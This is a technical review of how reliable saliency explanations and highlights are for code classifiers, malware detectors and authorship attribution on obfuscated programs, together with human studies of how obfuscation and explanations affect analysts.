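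#### Evidence that survives in JavaScript

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* tests how well classifiers can tell which of 20 language models wrote a program. The paper's own classifier, CodeT5-JSA, identified the correct model for 86.0% of the original programs, 83.6% of programs whose names a tool had shortened, and 79.9% of programs that had been obfuscated and then partly restored.

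A deobfuscator that works only from the obfuscated file can't add information about who wrote it, so the evidence behind the 79.9% must already have been in that file, even if it would be harder for a classifier to use there. The obfuscation included flattened control flow and encoded strings but apparently not virtualisation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Tigress. Language models may also write code in more regular ways than people do.

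### Unstable explanations in malware detection

Highlighting can still give the wrong score to evidence that a classifier uses. None of the studies above ran a deletion test on Tigress code, but research on malware detectors shows that explanations easily go wrong even when every feature has a readable name.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, represented Android apps using 295 features, such as the permission to read text messages. They trained random forests and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and the rule-producing methods Anchor and LORE. They then scored the overlap between two explanations' top features from 0 to 1.

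For the same app and the same classifier, the average overlap between explanation methods was below 0.3. In one example, LIME scored the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP scored it as evidence against. At least some of the methods must have been misleading, although part of the disagreement comes from comparing ranked lists with rules of varying length.

Fan and colleagues trained nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. The overlap between explanations of these forests was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP but below 0.4 for LEMNA. For one app, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest listed the app as not sending text messages, while its rule for the 100-tree forest listed it as sending them. The app was the same in both cases, so one of the rules was wrong about it.

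LIME and SHAP appear more stable here than in the tests on *VulDeePecker*, where fewer than half of their top ten tokens stayed the same between runs. A fixed list of 295 features is probably easier to explain than a sequence of tokens, and obfuscation makes the sequence longer. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, since a method that always marked the same five features would be perfectly stable.

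#### Shared credit in SHAP

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine what happens when features depend on each other. Packing (compressing or encrypting a program until it runs) and obfuscation change many features of a file at once, such as its byte statistics, strings and list of imported functions, so these features carry much of the same information.

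SHAP has to decide what the model's output would be if some features were unknown. The conditional version averages over files that agree with the known features. Suppose $m$ features all reveal the same fact, but the classifier uses only one of them. If that feature alone would get a score of $\phi$, conditional SHAP gives each of the $m$ features

$$\phi_j = \frac{\phi}{m}$$

With $\phi = 0.6$ and three such features, each gets 0.2, including the two that the classifier ignores.

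A partial connection is enough to cause this problem. Let a classifier use only feature $B$, with output $g(B)$, while feature $R$ is merely correlated with it. The score of $R$ is then

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\big)$$

If the average output is 0.5 over all files and 0.9 over files with the same value of $R$, the unused feature scores 0.2. In another dataset, where the second average is 0.3, it scores −0.1 for the same classifier and file.

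The interventional version avoids this by filling in unknown features with values from unrelated files. The objection about unfamiliar inputs then applies again, because the classifier has to make predictions on combinations that no real program has, such as the byte statistics of a packed file with the imports of an ordinary one.

In an experiment on Windows programs, Mohseni and colleagues added an exact copy of each of 20 features. The original features' total score fell from 4.08 to 2.06, the copies received 2.26, and the detector's accuracy didn't change. The researchers describe the detector as fixed, but they also say that its decision trees split on some of the copies, which is possible only if the trees were retrained. In that case the new detector did use the copies, and SHAP correctly credited them. The experiment shows that adding redundant features can halve a feature's score,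 but it is weaker evidence that SHAP credits features a model doesn't use, which the equations establish separately.

Integrated Gradients doesn't share this error, because the gradient is zero for any input that doesn't affect the network's output. However, a network trained on virtualised code may actually use many redundant traces of one call. Each trace would then get a small score, and the pale highlight would accurately reflect how the network uses them.

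### Deobfuscating before highlighting

The most obvious remedy is to deobfuscate the code and then highlight the result. How well this works depends on the obfuscation and the tool used to reverse it.

Renaming is the easiest case. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 55 million pairs of original and renamed code in seven programming languages, and the models learned to translate in both directions. But a model that replaces `VAR_0` with a meaningful name can only suggest a likely one. If an author classifier then highlights `counter`, the programmer may never have written that word.

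For structural changes, *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine language models on decompiled C and C++ programs. One of the six transformations was bogus control flow, which inserts branches that don't affect the result. The table compares the obfuscated code with three models' attempts to clean it up. The semantic score combines the similarity of two vectors with the overlap in parameters, global variables, calls and return values. Reading effort is estimated from counts of operators and operands.

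| Version of the code | Match with the original text | Semantic score | Reading effort (ten thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | 33.2% | 71.0% | 19.6 |
| Cleaned up by Qwen2.5-Coder | 49.4% | 73.3% | 11.6 |
| Cleaned up by OpenAI o1 | 36.0% | 70.3% | 10.1 |
| Cleaned up by DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 reduced the estimated reading effort by almost two thirds, but its output had a slightly lower semantic score than the input code. The model may have removed some real logic along with the bogus branches. For someone interpreting a highlight, that would be worse than unreadable code, because nothing in the tidy result shows that it is wrong.

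With all six transformations combined, DeepSeek-R1 had a semantic score of 62.9%, ahead of two smaller models, one trained specifically on deobfuscation (58.3%) and the other on other kinds of binary analysis (54.6%). The score measures similarity, not whether two programs behave the same, so 62.9% doesn't mean that 62.9% of the programs were correct.

The benchmark is limited evidence about Tigress output because its six transformations did not include virtualisation and all of its models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Models have improved greatly at programming since then, so the results should be read as a lower limit on what current models can do. The judgement that Tigress output is incomprehensible dates from 2022, when an analyst had to decode the interpreter largely by hand. A Tigress file contains every handler as C source, so a capable model can in principle write a decoder for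 the bytecode and check it by running the program. Experiments are needed to show how reliably current models do this.

Highlights are harder to interpret in virtualised programs without source code. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) trains a language model to find the core structures of the virtual machine in compiled code without running the code, displays them in a graph of the program's execution paths, and reports high precision. Such a tool could show an analyst that a highlight lies on the interpreter, which would at least prevent a misreading, but it would not recover the original line that the bytecode came from.

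Older tools such as Xyntia and QSynth reverse virtualisation by running code and finding simpler expressions that give the same results. According to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, Xyntia can process only snippets, and QSynth needs a person to point out the obfuscated regions.

Even after perfect deobfuscation, a highlight on the recovered code explains a different prediction from the one the classifier made on the obfuscated file. If the two predictions disagree, the highlight doesn't explain the original label, and even if they agree, the classifier may have used different evidence for each. Agreement is enough for an analyst who only wants a checkable reason for the label, but not for a developer who wants to know what the obfuscator failed to hide.

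When a language model deobfuscates a program for author attribution, it chooses its own loops, names and declarations. Classifiers can tell 20 language models apart by their code, so some of the style in the result will be the model's. A highlight on a neatly written loop may therefore reflect the model's style more than the suspect's.

### Carrying source positions through the obfuscator

Compilers can record which source line each machine instruction came from, so that a debugger can show the right line. An obfuscator could similarly write the original line number beside every token it generates. The highlighting tool would then add up the scores by original line. In the earlier example, the scores of the 300 pale tokens would again add up to 0.6 for the `scanf` line.

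This would reverse the spreading without requiring anyone to understand the obfuscated code. It would also test directly whether the highlighted code still matches one construct. If nearly all the relevance fell on tokens that share one line number, the match would be intact.

Shared code is the main difficulty. A handler that serves both `scanf` and `printf` belongs to two lines, and the interpreter's loop belongs to all of them. It is more honest to list the relevance scores for shared code under a separate heading, such as "interpreter", than to divide them equally among the lines, which would be arbitrary. If most of the relevance ends up under that heading, the scores by line explain little of the prediction.

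Occlusion analysis already ties relevance to the original lines, but using recorded positions would require only one obfuscated version and one set of scores. Comparing the two methods would be a useful check because their errors differ. Occlusion underrates a line when another line provides the same clue, while results from recorded positions are only as faithful as the token scores.

Like occlusion analysis, recorded positions require the original source code, so they don't help an examiner who has only a malware sample.

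### Translating or matching the highlighted region

An examiner can instead ask a language model to explain the highlighted region alone. If the region is bytecode, the model also needs the interpreter and, in practice, most of the file. The examiner can check the explanation by writing a small program from it and comparing the program's outputs with the original function's on many inputs. Matching outputs would support the explanation of what the function does, but not the claim that the classifier based its decision on that function.

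A translation is also more useful for some tasks than for others. When a malware detector highlights bytecode that reads a user's messages, knowing what the bytecode does may be all an analyst needs. But if an author classifier highlights the bytecode of the `scanf` call, the translation is "reads a whole number", which every competitor's program does. The author's habit showed in how they wrote the line, and the obfuscator may have removed those details.

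*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) proposes showing analysts a similar function from known malware instead of highlights. The system splits a program into functions, turns each one into a vector with a language model, and looks for the nearest functions in a database. It labels the program malicious if a large enough share of its functions resemble malicious ones. It then picks the function with the closest match in the most likely malware family and shows it beside that match. On about 40,000 programs, the detection F1 was 0.96.

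Gradient methods can give every part of an obfuscated program a score, even if the scores are hard to interpret, so Karbab overstates the problem in arguing that ordinary neural detectors can't locate the functions behind their verdict. Retrieval still has an advantage over highlighting, because the similar functions it shows as evidence were used to reach the verdict rather than reconstructed afterward.

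The method depends on finding a match that a person can read. In the paper's main example, the obfuscated version adds an instruction that does nothing, uses a different register and replaces a few commands with equivalent ones, but the original loop is still recognisable. By contrast, a virtualised function looks like an interpreter, so its nearest neighbours in the database may just be other interpreters.

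## What programmers and analysts gain from highlights

A highlight is useful if it helps someone do a task better, such as judging whether an alarm is real or finding a flaw sooner. Few experiments have measured this. Researchers have more often compared highlights with the code programmers look at, or asked programmers whether they found the highlights helpful.

### Where people look and what models mark

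For *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021), Paltenghi and Pradel had 91 people do the same task as two neural networks, which was to name a Java method from its body. A web page blurred the code, and participants moved the mouse or cursor to make tokens readable for a moment. This produced 1,508 maps of human attention. Each network has regular attention and copy attention, which picks words from the code to reuse in the name. Pradel and Paltenghi (2023), in a talk with the same title, gave the rank correlations between the networks' attention and people's:

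| Network and type of attention | All methods | Methods the network named fairly well (F1 of 0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

A person and a copy mechanism both pick out words that would fit the name, so their agreement may not carry over to a classifier that only outputs a label. Participants mostly agreed with each other about which tokens mattered, so differences between them can't explain the low values for regular attention.

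Mouse movements measure reading only indirectly. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking instead. They recorded 27 programmers writing summaries of 68 Java methods, and used SHAP to score how much each token influenced the summaries of six language models. For any model, the correlation between these scores and the programmers' gaze was statistically significant in at most 22% of the methods, where chance alone would give about 5%. Even among those methods, the correlation was often near 0.5 in one and near −0.5 in another. Any two models, by contrast, agreed significantly on 85% of the methods. The models relied more than people on comments, literals and return values, and less on method calls.

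Agreement with people went with better results in the method-name study, but it had no significant relation to the quality of the summaries in the eye-tracking study. Results for other tasks are also mixed. According to Li and colleagues, *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) found that a code model's attention resembled programmers' gaze when they answered questions about code. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found consistent disagreement when the task was to write code.

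### Why disagreement doesn't make a highlight unfaithful

A classifier may rely on a feature that an analyst would sensibly ignore, such as `play.google.com` in the Android malware example. A faithful highlight must then differ from what the analyst would have marked, and this difference is valuable because it shows what the classifier relies on.

Gaze, too, is an imperfect measure of importance, because people look longer at code that is hard to process. A programmer may recognise `scanf` at a glance and rely on it, then spend several seconds on a nested expression that turns out not to matter. The correlations in the eye-tracking study can't show whether SHAP was the wrong measure or the models work differently from people, but a deletion test could at least check the SHAP scores.

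Agreement between a model's highlights and human gaze doesn't prove that the highlights are faithful, because researchers can train a model to agree. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for attention that differed from each word's share of the total recorded gaze time. The model was meant to predict gaze, and it did so better than an earlier method on all three of their datasets. A classifier trained this way would have more natural-looking attention highlights, but its label could still depend on tokens other than the highlighted ones.

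*From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites an experiment in which background colours in a code editor changed novices' eye movements but did not significantly affect their comprehension.

### Vulnerability review and malware analysis

*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) presents WAVES, a detector that scores individual statements, and reports two small studies of its highlights. In one, ten participants saw five vulnerable functions in which WAVES had marked the right statement. For every function, more than 70% agreed that the highlight helped them find and fix the flaw. These are opinions about correct highlights, and the study didn't measure whether anyone found a flaw faster or what happened when a highlight was wrong.

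In the other study, ten people compared WAVES with LineVul's attention ranking on five functions where WAVES was right and LineVul was wrong. Most preferred WAVES on four of them. On the fifth, half found the correct highlight no more helpful than the incorrect one. The paper suggests that some flaws are hard to recognise even when a tool highlights them, in which case an analyst can't use the highlight to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

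Experiments with written explanations have measured performance more carefully. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied alarms from analysis tools that apply fixed rules. In their preliminary study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether alarms were real, using GPT-4's explanations and an ordinary tool's own messages in turn. Those who started with GPT-4's explanations were right 52% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary messages. Those who started with the ordinary messages were right 30% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 24% with the ordinary messages. Neither difference was significant, yet 13 of the 20 participants preferred GPT-4's explanations.

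The researchers then redesigned their tool. A language model now searches the project and reads the rule behind the alarm, and the explanation links to each step of the data flow. Twenty-four participants used both versions on different alarms, some of them false:

| Outcome | Earlier version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Typical time per alarm | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
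| Correct fixes | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

The odds of a better fix were 2.6 times as high with the new version, which is promising, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 7.09). Trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. Some participants said in interviews that the links made the work easier without making the verdict more believable. That may be reasonable, since an explanation should raise trust only when the alarm is right. Everyone had an explanation in both rounds, so the experiment didn't measure how much having one helps.

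For *TraceRAG* (2025), malware analysis specialists rated reports that a language model wrote about Android apps. They judged the final verdict accurate in 53% of 30 responses and inaccurate in 17%, and were unsure in the other 30%. Evidently, a detailed report doesn't always let a specialist check the verdict. The study didn't compare these specialists with others who worked without the reports.

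None of these studies scored people's answers on the same alarms with and without a classifier's highlights. It is therefore unknown whether highlights make reviewers more accurate or faster.

### How much obfuscation costs a reader

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of obfuscation on readers more directly in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, which reports five experiments with 74 students. The students worked on decompiled Java code from a racing game and a chat program, which they could run and debug. Their tasks included understanding the code, such as finding the part that counts laps, and changing it, such as making the car never run out of fuel.

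The researchers tested renamed identifiers and opaque predicates. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows but a reader can't easily work out. It lets the obfuscator add branches of bogus code that never run, which roughly tripled the length of both programs. Three of the experiments compared obfuscated code with clear code:

| Obfuscation and students | Correct comprehension answers, clear / obfuscated | Mean minutes per correct answer, clear / obfuscated | Correct changes, clear / obfuscated |
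|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 Master's | 11 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 7.4 / 19.0 | 15 of 18 / 8 of 20 |
| Renaming, 22 PhD | 23 of 38 / 27 of 44 | 4.8 / 12.5 | 33 of 38 / 24 of 40 |
| Opaque predicates, 16 Master's | 20 of 32 / 19 of 28 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 21 of 32 / 22 of 28 |

Renaming more than doubled the time readers took to answer a comprehension question correctly, while opaque predicates had no significant effect on that time. Renaming also made readers less likely to change the code correctly. It is "mild" only in that it keeps the program's structure. Names probably mattered more for these tasks because a reader who sees `fuel` can go straight to the right place and ignore the bogus branches. A highlight on a renamed variable may therefore be much harder to interpret than one on `scanf`, even in the same line.

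Success rates alone can hide how much obfuscation slows people down. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017) tested a data obfuscation method with 15 Master's students. Their success rate didn't change significantly, but they completed only a sixth as many successful attacks in the same amount of time.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions with pencil and paper, without running the code. Accuracy fell from 40% on the original functions to 31% when an obfuscator had changed both names and control flow. In JavaScript it fell from 43% to 16%, but in Python it rose from 38% to 48%. The researchers suggest that removing familiar names made readers of Python trace the code more carefully. The rise could also easily be due to chance,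 because each Python figure rests on only about 60 answers, but the drop in JavaScript is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

None of these experiments tested virtualisation. They tested whether people understood what a program does, but to use an author highlight, people would have to recognise how someone writes code.

How easily someone can understand code also depends on the help they have. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts analysing two compiled programs. With a language model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts, who gained little.

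### Tokens, concepts or sentences

Highlights compete with summaries in terms of code concepts and with plain-language explanations. One test suits all three: does the explanation help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of such predictions without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it. Then

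$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, which means the explanation removes 30% of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation is misleading.

They applied the test to 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered questions differed in at most two details. The gain was between 11% and 37%, and models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were also language models and the questions didn't involve code, so the figures may not hold for programmers.

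*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for concept-level explanations. The method starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the model's confidence in its original output, until the model predicts that output. It then sorts the selected tokens into categories such as conditionals, loops and indentation, and adds up the results over thousands of outputs. The results showed that a small model that completes Python code relied more on indentation and punctuation than on conditional logic.

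The 37 participants in one study found these summaries readable and informative. But the overlap between the model's reasons and developers' reasons was only 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for writing tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with gaze, the low overlap isn't evidence against the method. The researchers also report that grouping cut the explanations' entropy, a measure of how widely importance is spread, by over half. However, grouping can never raise entropy. Sorting four equally important tokens into two pairs lowers it from 2 bits to 1, even if the pairs are meaningless.

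In the prediction test, some formats help the reader more than others. Suppose an author classifier relies on the `--` in `sum += n--;`, and someone splits the line into `sum += n;` and `n = n - 1;`. A reader who saw a dark `--` might expect the label to change, although the score alone can't guarantee it. The category "operators" is less helpful because both versions contain operators. The sentence "this author decrements variables inside larger expressions" lets the reader predict the result correctly, if it is true. But if a separate language model wrote that sentence from the relevance scores, it may have added a reason that the classifier never used.

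Concept summaries also have a particular problem with virtualised code, because their categories come from the syntax tree, which mostly represents the interpreter after virtualisation. A summary might then show that the classifier relies on array constants and `switch` cases. This would be accurate and readable, but an analyst would learn little about the author from it.

### An experiment with highlights on obfuscated code

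The obfuscation experiments didn't show readers highlights, and the studies of highlights and explanations didn't compare ordinary with obfuscated code. An experiment could combine the two by using the prediction test. Researchers would train an author classifier on normalised programs and their Tigress-obfuscated versions. Each reader would receive a program, its predicted author and one of three displays: the real highlight, a random highlight with the same amount of colour, or no highlight. The reader would then see an altered version of the program and say whether the classifier still predicts the same author.

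The alterations should be small edits to the original source, such as splitting a declaration, and half of them should change the label so that always answering "same" is right only half the time. One edit can change much of Tigress's output, so the display would need to mark the differences. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% correct with 80% power, the researchers would need about 350 answers per condition. With three displays and two kinds of code, they would need roughly 175 readers judging 12 programs each, or more if answers from the same person are strongly correlated.

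The random highlights are a control, since any colour might make people read more carefully. The researchers should also run a deletion test on the same files. If the highlights passed it on both kinds of code but helped readers only on the normalised programs, the problem would probably be that the other programs are hard to read. Another group could repeat the Tigress task with a language model's help. If the real highlights helped this group but not the unaided readers, the obstacle would be the difficulty of reading the code, which better tools could remove.
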